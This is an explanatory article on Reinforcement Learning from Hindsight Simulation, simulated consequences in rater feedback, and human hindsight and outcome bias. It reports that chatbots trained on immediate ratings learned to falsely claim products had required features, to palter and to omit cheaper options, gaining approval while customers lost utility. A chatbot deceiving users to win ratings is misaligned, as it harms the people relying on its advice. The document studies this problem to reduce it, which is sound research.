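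If the effect on loneliness is real, ratings of single answers would be unlikely to reveal it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of phoning a relative might rate the answer 5 on reading it and 5 again after dinner. Both ratings would be fair to the recipe, and even a careful user would have no reason to lower them for one missed call, which probably makes little difference to loneliness. To detect an effect that builds up over many missed calls, a developer has to compare groups of people who use AI differently, preferably assigned at random, and ask them about their lives instead of the answers.

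## Showing raters simulated consequences before they judge

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and many users never report back. Liang and colleagues, who ran the experiments with the shop's chatbot, propose simulating the consequences instead. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a model generates a plausible outcome of the user's decision, and the rater sees that outcome before judging the chatbot.

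Liang and colleagues published the current version of their paper in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It covers shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. An earlier version analysed the benefit of simply delaying human feedback. With simulation, developers can get training data without exposing real people to bad outcomes.

### From a chat to a training signal

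In RLHS, a user asks the chatbot for advice and then makes a decision, such as buying set B or leaving without a television. A model that has not seen the exchange then simulates what follows, for example whether set B turns out to have 8K. The rater considers both the chat and this outcome before giving a judgment. The developer trains the chatbot on many such judgments, as in ordinary RLHF.

In the experiments, a language model also did the rating. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who visited two shops, talked with the chatbot in each, decided what to buy, and then chose the shop whose service it found more satisfactory. To decide on a purchase, it first reasoned in writing and then took the option (set A, B, C or nothing) to which it gave the highest probability. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which played the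 chatbots. They used 10,000 of these for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained models on 1,200 further scenarios.

The researchers used two training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) carries out the last step of ordinary RLHF, gradually adjusting the chatbot towards new answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model because it directly makes the preferred answer in each stored pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

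### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define the utility of a course of events as a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Here r₀ is the reward in the first step after the chat, N is the number of further steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When this sum covers events that have already happened, it is their hindsight value.

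Before anything has happened, a rater can only estimate the sum. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "set B has 8K", and let z be the person's state of mind after the chat. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if s is true and the person acts on z. The two estimates are then

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

expected hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

where both sums run over all possible states. In the foresight value, b(s | z) is the probability that the person gives to each state after talking with the chatbot. In the expected hindsight value, P(s | w) is the probability that the simulator gives to it, based on its own information w.

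The state of mind z appears in EU in both formulas, because the chat affects what the person does and the chatbot deserves credit or blame for that. The chat also affects how likely a good outcome seems, but only in the foresight value.

In the example with three televisions, the shop's data listed no resolution for set B, which cost $1,010. Suppose the true chance that B has 8K is 30%, and the simulator also estimates 30%. One chatbot tells the shopper that B has 8K, so the shopper is 99% sure and buys it. Another says that B's resolution is unlisted and recommends set C, which costs $1,438 and has 8K. Buying B is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. Buying C is worth 1 if B lacks 8K, but only 1010/1438, or about 0.70, if B also has 8K, because B is cheaper.

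| Chatbot's advice | Purchase | Foresight value | Expected hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B has 8K" | B | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.40 |
| "B's resolution is unlisted; C has 8K" | C | 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91 | 0.91 |

A rater relying on foresight slightly prefers the false assurance, while a rater given simulated hindsight prefers the honest answer by a wide margin. RLHS doesn't calculate these averages directly. Each simulation draws one outcome, and over thousands of comparisons the draws push the chatbot towards the advice with the higher average.

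### How much a short simulation leaves out

Some consequences take years to arrive, and a simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. Suppose a developer compares two chatbots by the utility that users get from each, and counts only the first N steps after the chat. The difference between the chatbots can then be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

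where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. In each omitted step, the rewards can differ by at most r_max − r_min. The discounts on the omitted steps are γᴺ⁺¹, γᴺ⁺², γᴺ⁺³ and so on, which add up to γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ). Multiplying the two gives the limit.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula becomes 0.9ᴺ⁺¹ × 2 / 0.1, or 20 × 0.9ᴺ⁺¹.

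The theorem extends this to ratings. It assumes a rater who follows the sigmoid formula from RLHF. If the rater's sensitivity, β, is 1, they pick the option with one more point of total utility about 73% of the time. Cutting off the future can move this probability anywhere within the range in the last column.

| Steps after the chat (N) | Largest possible error | Chance that the rater picks the better option |
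|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | Nearly 0% to nearly 100% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.5% to 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.09 | 71% to 75% |

Utility over an unlimited future can differ by at most 20 points, so an error of 18 is nearly as large as the whole range. Simulating ten steps still guarantees very little. Simulating fifty is nearly as good as an unlimited view, but if each step is a month, the simulation has to cover more than four years. These are worst cases, and one step can sometimes be enough to show most of what matters. In the television shop, most of the utility depends on whether the set has the required feature, which one step can reveal.

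The theorem supports only part of the case for RLHS. It compares a long view of events with a short one, and Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case with N = 0. But the theorem's rater ignores everything after step N, while a real person who rates an answer on the spot tries to guess what will follow. A well-informed guess can be much better than the bound implies, so the theorem doesn't prove that hindsight beats foresight. It also doesn't show that simulated events resemble real ones. A longer simulation covers more of the future but gives the simulator more chances to make errors.

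In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues state two assumptions about hindsight: people can accurately estimate all the rewards they have received so far, and the AI's output does not change how the world responds to a given action. A shopper who never checks the resolution violates the first assumption, but a simulation can satisfy it by telling the rater the result.

Raters may also keep forecasting after they have seen an outcome. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished behaviour partly by how they imagine it will continue, and that they also consider what else could have happened. They may prefer a choice with a lower actual reward if the alternative could easily have ended badly. If so, raters who see a simulated outcome guess less, but they still don't judge by total reward alone.

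### Why the simulator must not read the chat

The claim that a chatbot cannot influence the signal depends on keeping the simulator independent of the chat. If the simulator is a language model, the developer can leave the chat out of its prompt, so that the prompt includes what the user bought but not how the chatbot described it. If the prompt also included the chatbot's statement that "B has 8K", the model might treat it as true and generate a happy customer. The chatbot's persuasion would then affect the hindsight rating too.

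Independence allows the simulator to be fairly inaccurate. In the example above, the expected hindsight value favours C as long as the simulator gives B less than about an 87% chance of having 8K. The true chance is 30%, but an estimate of 10% or 70% would lead to the same recommendation.

A larger error would distort training. Suppose the simulator always gives B a 90% chance. Buying B then has an expected hindsight value of 0.80, compared with about 0.73 for C, so training rewards the chatbot for getting shoppers to buy B. If a false assurance is the most effective way to do that, training rewards the false assurance too. Liang and colleagues correctly argue that the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate the simulator's errors, because its output does not affect them. But the chatbot can still learn to steer users towards products that the simulator overrates.

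The chatbot could also influence the rater. In RLHS, the rater considers the chat as well as the outcome, so a friendly tone or a good excuse could still earn a better score, even if the outcome is simulated independently of the chatbot.

### Partial and oracle hindsight

The amount of hindsight the rater gets also matters. With partial hindsight, the rater learns only what a person would in real life. For example, a customer who buys set B learns about that set but not about the ones left in the shop. With oracle hindsight, the rater learns everything about the outcome and the alternatives.

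Liang and colleagues give an example in which partial hindsight fails. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Machines A ($950) and B ($770) have them, and nothing is listed about the racks of machine C ($584). A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that A and C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought C. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that A was the only suitable machine, so the customer paid $180 more than necessary.

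Buying A has a true utility of 770/950, or about 0.81, which is much better than the −1 for a machine without adjustable racks. But a customer with partial hindsight would be fully satisfied, because A has the racks and the customer doesn't learn that B has them too. The chatbot can therefore leave out cheaper options without losing approval. Oracle hindsight would expose the omission. However, it requires knowledge of every alternative, which is feasible for three dishwashers but much harder for three possible careers.

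### Chatbots trained in a simulated shop

In the simulated shop, hindsight training turned a loss for customers into a small gain. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, using customer ratings that the researchers rescaled. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcomes unless noted otherwise.

| Training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
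| PPO, partial hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only a purchase without the required feature scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product that lacked the feature they required. They still gave the chatbot near-perfect ratings. Anyone choosing between these chatbots by their ratings would pick the worst one for customers.

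Customers did better with DPO than with PPO when training used immediate ratings. This may be because PPO keeps generating new answers and can find more ways to raise the reward model's score, while DPO learns only from stored pairs. With partial hindsight, the two methods gave the same utility.

Llama-2-7B, the chatbot's own model, simulated outcomes less accurately than the model ten times its size, yet customers did almost as well when it was the simulator. This result matters most for the theory because it fits the argument that a simulator can be crude if it is independent. It is also encouraging for developers of the most advanced models, who may have no stronger model to use as a simulator.

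The gain is modest in absolute terms, because a utility of 0.18 is only slightly better than the 0 for buying nothing.

The transcripts show how the advice changed. In one, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. The data listed this feature for sets A and B but left it blank for set C, the cheapest. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that all three had it, and the customer bought C. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that the data didn't specify whether C could play 3D films, and recommended B, the cheaper of the two sets that could. In another example, on Liang and colleagues' project page, the hindsight-trained chatbot told the customer that no set on offer had 8K.

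*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what immediate ratings had taught the chatbots from the earlier experiments by varying what the data contained about the cheapest product. When the required feature was unlisted, RLHF on immediate ratings raised the share of replies claiming the product had it from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the data showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The training had mainly weakened the link between the chatbot's claims and the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the product. Those probabilities did not suggest that the model had become confused about the facts.

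The same study compared chatbots before and after RLHF and found more "paltering" afterwards, or misleading people with statements that are literally true. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points of utility before RLHF and 0.89 after, more than the loss for claims without evidence. This is a concern for partial hindsight, because checking the purchased item exposes false claims about it but not misleading omissions about the other items. The study did not establish whether hindsight training reduces paltering.

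*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), by a separate team, found a similar problem in models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were told to stay truthful. The results support the idea that approval given before the outcome encourages deception, but the study didn't test hindsight as a remedy. The evidence for RLHS still comes mainly from the team that developed it.

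### Effects outside the shop

Liang and colleagues also tested whether training on shopping tasks affected how the models did on other tasks. TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and they used a version with one true and one false option for each question. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize invented content in a text. TrustLLM covers several aspects of trustworthiness, including sycophancy and privacy. On all three, the model trained on hindsight ratings did better than the one trained on immediate ratings. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on HaluEval and TrustLLM.

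| Test | Before training | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering (accuracy) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, invented content (average accuracy) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusals of privacy-sensitive requests | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

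On HaluEval, much of the gap between RLHS and RLHF exists because RLHF worsened performance. In question answering, for instance, RLHF lowered accuracy by seven percentage points, while RLHS raised it by one. RLHS produced larger gains on TrustLLM. In its privacy test, models received requests for email addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages. The share of replies that disclosed a correct address fell from 13% to 9% with RLHS and rose to 16% with RLHF.

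Surprisingly, training on televisions and laptops affects the handling of email addresses. Hindsight training may reward a general habit of admitting what the data doesn't show, which would explain the effect. This explanation needs more evidence, because several of the differences in the table are small and the table gives no error margins.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues first used human participants when they tested the finished chatbots. They recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific and used ten scenarios drawn at random from the test set. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were trained with DPO.

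Participants saw a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products with hidden features. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price or go straight to a decision, and the chatbot gave replies the researchers had generated in advance. After a second round of questions, participants decided whether to buy and gave their immediate rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers calculated a regret rate from the returns.

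| | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, a gap that chance alone could easily produce between groups of this size. Customers of the RLHF chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but a company that asked only for ratings at the end of the chat would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good.

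Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the RLHS chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not significantly among those who used the RLHF chatbot (p = 0.47). Customers can judge right away how good a purchase is likely to be if the chatbot describes products honestly, but not if it oversells everything, because bad purchases then look as promising as good ones. Training on hindsight could therefore make later immediate ratings more useful, although one small experiment cannot establish this.

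The study had 200 participants but fewer independent observations. The ten people who shared a scenario and a chatbot drew on the same prepared replies, so one unusually misleading reply could affect all of them. Liang and colleagues report very small p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in true utility, but these come from t-tests, which normally assume independent observations. RLHS did better across the scenarios, which is reassuring, but there were only ten, all about shopping.

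Participants who didn't buy learned nothing new before they gave their second rating, so their ratings would not correct a chatbot that talked people out of a good purchase. This kind of hindsight therefore corrects overselling better than underselling. Comparing two shops, as in the training, may help a little, because a customer who finds a good television in one shop can rate the other lower for its discouraging advice.

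Participants gave both ratings within a session of about five minutes, so the study cannot show how people would rate the same advice after using a product for months.

The outcome was only a fact check on one listed feature, so a developer with such a shop could also compare the chatbot's claims with the product data and penalise false ones directly, without simulating a customer. Real outcomes are often less clear. In interviews for the BITE study, Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that checking an answer could lower a person's opinion of it, confirm that opinion or leave the person unsure. Some participants whose attempts went badly still valued parts of the answer. Knowing that an outcome was bad can also make raters too harsh on advice that was reasonable when the chatbot gave it.

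### How well a model stands in for the rater

People judged the finished chatbots in this study, but Llama-3.1-70B produced the training labels. Liang and colleagues checked the model against human judgments in ten of the training scenarios, with thirty people evaluating each one. The model's shop preference matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched those of participants with 95% accuracy.

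Ten matches out of ten are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. If the model agreed with the majority in only 75% of all scenarios, it would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten of a random sample. Using the majority vote also hides disagreement, because a scenario in which 16 of 30 people prefer one shop counts the same as one in which all 30 do.

Predicting individual people's choices is harder. In an experiment from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did better than guessing for 79.2% of the buyers. The paper concludes that such feedback may help with early checks but is too inaccurate to replace people. The task was probably harder than the one in the shop because people differ over which description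 they like, while most agree that a television without the required resolution is a bad purchase.

Simulated people may also accept correction too easily. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models that played students with a specific misconception. After feedback, the models tended to abandon the misconception and solve the problem from scratch. Feedback that addressed their misconception had barely more effect than feedback that addressed a different one.

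A simulated shopper who learns that set B lacks 8K might likewise drop the earlier belief at once and blame the chatbot. Real people can be more stubborn, like the Claude users who kept believing false claims after losing money or damaging relationships. The scale for the simulated ratings also favored low scores for false claims. Its description of a score of 1 includes "misleading or incorrect information", so a model that has just been shown that a claim was false has clear instructions to give a low score. In the human study, hindsight ratings of the RLHF chatbot fell only to an average of 2.65 and varied widely.

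### Advice that is harder to simulate

The television shop suits an independent simulator unusually well because the customer has four options, and a simulator given the customer's choice doesn't need the text of the chat. The consequences of many other outputs depend on their exact wording. Simulating an employer's response to a cover letter, for example, requires the text of the letter. The developer can still withhold the chatbot's explanation of why the letter is good, but not the letter itself, so a chatbot could learn to write letters that do better in the simulation than with real employers.

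Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, accept this risk in a related method for advice that affects society. Their simulator reads the user's request and the chatbot's answer, then lists events that could follow and further events that could follow from those. It rates how likely, severe and immediate each event is, and describes how the events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners. The chatbot then revises its answer in response. The researchers can use the revised answers directly or train the chatbot to produce similar ones with DPO.

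GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the revised answers to those from a multi-model debate method in 92%, 76% and 54% of comparisons on three sets of safety tests. The 54% figure came from prompts that hid harmful requests in long stories, which also made the consequences harder to predict. Because the judge was another model that read only text, these figures don't show whether anyone who followed the advice would have been better off.

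Sun and colleagues also tried a case based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, with names and dates left out. The first answer explained how to build software that detects an emissions test. After the simulation predicted investigations and public anger, the revised answer advised against building it. The simulator may have drawn on accounts of the scandal in its training data, so the example is weak evidence that it can predict new events.

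Sun and colleagues found that 71.6% of the errors they observed in the simulations were causal inconsistencies and only 1.4% were factual errors. This is a serious weakness for hindsight ratings, because a rater who sees a harm that the advice would not have caused may rate good advice poorly. Even an accurate prediction did not always improve the answer. In one test, the simulator correctly identified people whom a planned robbery would affect, but the revised answer still advised the would-be robber to keep the driver waiting there as briefly as possible.

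Researchers have used generated scenarios to collect feedback before. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), a model produced hypothetical sequences of events, and users scored each step. The researchers trained a reward model on these scores and used it to train an agent, an AI system that acts in an environment. The users judged behaviour they could see in full, whereas an RLHS rater judges advice whose effects depend on what somebody does with it.

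Some tasks need no simulation because their real consequences arrive quickly. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes SELF, a method for training agents that act step by step. After each action, the system records the resulting feedback. A teacher model then reassesses the action using the original task and this feedback, and a student model learns to choose actions as the teacher would, without seeing the feedback in advance. If a command fails within a second, the developer can use the actual failure instead of relying on a simulator. This is not possible for advice about a mortgage or a medical decision, because the consequences take much longer to appear.

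## How knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

A hindsight rating rests on more evidence than an immediate one, but knowing the outcome can distort it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a shopper that a used television has a 90% chance of lasting another year. The shopper buys it, and it breaks after a month. Hindsight bias would lead the shopper to believe that the breakdown was easy to foresee. Outcome bias is the error of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the adviser could have known at the time. A shopper with this bias might accept that the risk was only 10% and still call the advice bad because the television broke.

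### Why outcomes look predictable afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an event and four possible outcomes. One event was the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been in light of the description.

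Students who read no outcome gave a British victory an average chance of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six such tests using four events, for a total of 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who read an outcome rated it more likely than people who read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks. Students who had read of a British victory rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1. A user whose rash turned out to be serious may likewise reread the chat, see a passing detail as an obvious warning sign, and blame the chatbot for missing it.

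In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcomes as more likely, by an average of 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than in the first experiment.

Attempts to repeat this second experiment have given mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and their pooled estimate was 0.12. An online atlas of replications lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. The size of the bias seems to depend heavily on the material or the people, so developers should not assume a shift of ten points.

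Some of the shift can also be justified. Fischhoff and Beyth describe drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each ball back. The first four draws give two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the urn probably contains more blue than it seemed to, and the estimate should rise to 4/7, or about 57%, if every mix was equally likely at the start.

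*Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier study in which people who had learned some facts misremembered their own guesses as closer to the truth than they had been, but also made better guesses about new objects. A user who lowers a rating after a bad outcome may likewise have both learned something about the chatbot and exaggerated how foreseeable the outcome was.

### Good decisions with bad results

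In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the odds behind a decision in order to isolate outcome bias. Twenty students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who had stopped working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They also rated other medical cases and versions in which the patient made the decision.

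In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version.

| Study and decision-maker | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, doctor | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

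In the replication, the gap was 1.10 standard deviations for the doctor's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, both large effects. Baron and Hershey's students gave the same rating to both versions in 46% of pairs, often because they remembered and repeated their first answer. Participants in the replication could not do that, which may partly explain the larger gap. Neither study included a version without an outcome, so it is unclear whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

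People disagree about whether the outcome should count when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said it should not, but those seven still showed the bias. Only 44 participants in the replication said the outcome should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Many users may therefore think a bad result makes advice bad by definition, and asking them to rate "the quality of the advice" won't stop them from rating the result.

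Results can also change whom people rely on. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate had twice chosen a deck of cards for both of them, with money at stake on each draw. When both draws won, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When both lost, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. Bad luck could similarly make users less willing to rely on a chatbot whose advice was sound.

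However, an outcome is legitimate evidence if the rater doesn't know what information the adviser had. If a shop's chatbot says a television has 8K and it turns out not to, a shopper who can't see the shop's product data has good reason to suspect the chatbot. A developer who can read both the data and the chat can tell whether the claim had a basis without knowing the outcome.

### Luck without any bias

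Luck causes errors even if raters have neither bias. If one piece of advice has a 0.6 chance of succeeding and another has a 0.5 chance, a rater who sees one outcome of each and prefers whichever succeeded can end up preferring the advice that was less likely to succeed.

| Outcomes | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the better advice succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| Only the worse advice succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% |
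| Both succeed | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| Both fail | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% |

Half of the comparisons are ties. Of those that produce a winner, 20/50, or 40%, favour the worse advice.

A reward model can still learn the right ranking from such data. Under the usual RLHF formula, a 60–40 split gives the better advice a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The difficulty is the number of cases needed to see the split. With n outcomes for each piece of advice, the standard error of the gap between their success rates, which measures how much that gap varies by chance, is

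√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n) = 0.7 / √n.

The true gap of 0.1 equals two standard errors when there are about 200 outcomes for each piece of advice. Even then, the observed gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. A developer who wants an 80% chance of passing that threshold needs about 400 outcomes for each.

A developer usually sees only one real outcome per user, and no two users are in quite the same situation. With simulated hindsight, the developer can generate 400 outcomes for the same advice to the same user. This removes most of the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct the simulator's errors. If the simulator gives the better advice a 45% chance of success instead of the true 60%, and so ranks it below worse advice, generating more outcomes only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

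### Bias that survives averaging

Training a reward model on thousands of cases cancels out outcome bias only if the undeserved credit raters give for good luck balances the undeserved blame they give for bad luck. For honest warnings, the two may not balance.

Baron and Hershey found that people judge a cautious choice partly by what the rejected gamble would have paid. Forty students rated choices about several gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and would learn the gamble's result whichever he chose. Students rated the choice of $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but at 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Similarly, a chatbot's warning about a contract can look like a mistake once the user learns that the contract was harmless.

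Suppose a chatbot warns of a harm that has a 10% chance of occurring. Given what was known at the time, an answer with the warning deserves a 4 out of 5, and an answer without it deserves a 3. If the harm doesn't occur, users give the first answer a 3.5 because it worried them, and the second a 4. If the harm does occur, they give the first a 5 and the second a 1.

| Answer | Deserved rating | No harm (90%) | Harm (10%) | Average |
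|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the warning | 4 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.65 |
| Without it | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.70 |

The answer without the warning gets a higher average rating, and more ratings would only confirm this. The warning lowers the rating by half a point in the nine cases out of ten where no harm occurs, so it would have to raise the rating by 4.5 points in the tenth to break even, but the scale allows a rise of only one point.

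The numbers above are invented, and real raters may rate caution more favourably. In Baron and Hershey's example, when the ratings are weighted by the odds, the choice of $200 averages 0.8 × 9.3 + 0.2 × 15.1 = 10.5. The gamble, which students rated at 7.5 when it paid and −6.5 when it didn't, averages 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × (−6.5) = 4.7. Students therefore rated the cautious choice higher overall, although the gamble was worth $240 on average. Outcome bias is most likely to reverse a ranking when the harm is rare and the warning burdens the user every time.

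### Rating the decision or the result

A developer can ask raters to judge advice by what the chatbot knew at the time or by how things turned out. Judging by the result is easier because raters do not need to know what information the chatbot had. It also does not excuse the chatbot for missing something it could have found out. If it could have looked up a television's resolution and did not, the disappointed buyer's low rating is useful. Baron and Hershey accept that punishing people more for worse consequences can make sense as a general rule, because it is usually hard to find out what those people knew.

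Rating the decision rather than its outcome takes luck out of the score, so fewer cases are needed. But the rater must know the odds, or the chatbot can get a high rating by misstating them.

RLHF researchers have a related dispute about how people compare sequences of actions, such as two routes through a game. Most methods assume that people prefer the sequence that collects more reward, which researchers call its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that preferences instead track regret, or how far each action falls short of the best one available:

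regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V*(sₜ) is the expected total reward from situation sₜ onwards if every choice is the best possible. Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected total reward from sₜ if the first action is aₜ and every later choice is the best possible.

In one of the paper's examples, every step towards a goal costs one point. Two routes start at the same place and take two steps each, so both have a partial return of −2. One leads towards the goal and has a regret of 0, while the other leaves the traveller further away and has a regret of 4. If people went by partial return, they would choose each route half the time. If they went by regret, they would choose the first with probability σ(4), or about 98%, under the sigmoid formula.

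Luck also doesn't affect regret, because Q* is an average over every possible outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $1,000. Buying it loses $1 on average, so the regret is $1 whether the ticket wins or loses. The partial return is $998 if it wins and -$2 if it loses.

Knox and colleagues report that regret fitted people's choices better than partial return did in a 2022 study by some of the same researchers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026) that the tasks in that study involved no chance. Without chance, regret gives the same ranking as the change in expected return, a measure that does count good and bad luck. The study therefore does not show that people ignore luck, and the surgery ratings suggest that they would count it.

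If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return, the reward model learns how each action compares with the best alternative, and the developer mistakes this for the reward. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake is harmless if the model learns the comparison perfectly, because the same behaviour is still optimal. But limited data causes errors in what the model learns, and the mistake can then lead to worse behaviour.

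Regret may also set the wrong standard, because it assumes perfect choices later. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that learns to prefer it and then drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In their study, changing what human raters believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. The same problem arises when advising people, since a complicated plan for paying off debts may be best if followed perfectly but worse than a simple one for somebody who is likely to miss a step.

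### Steering raters towards one standard

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether developers can get raters to apply a chosen standard. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid, then compared pairs of routes. Some saw each route's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these measures, and a third set answered a question worded to steer them towards one. For partial return, the question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, it was which path reflected better decision-making. Control groups got no such help and, in the tests of wording, answered a neutral question about which path they preferred.

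| Method | People per group | Moved choices towards partial return | Moved choices towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the measure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the measure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |
| Changing the question, in a game with chance | 10 | Not tested | Not significantly |

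Showing people the regret measure worked, but it requires knowing the true reward, which a chatbot's developer doesn't. Teaching people to calculate regret worked within one game. The researchers suspect that learning this and then a second game tired people out, although the control group there already judged largely by regret, which left less room for change.

The last row is the most relevant to outcome bias, because a vehicle that entered a tunnel came out at a random place and could be lucky or unlucky. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect there. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly moved their choices towards regret instead. With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it gives developers little reason to expect that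 a carefully worded question will make raters disregard luck.

### Which remedies have evidence

Fischhoff's second experiment showed that telling people to disregard the outcome does not work well. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on that work, the bias arises when people do not realise how much observing an event has changed their view of the world. This makes the change hard for them to correct for.

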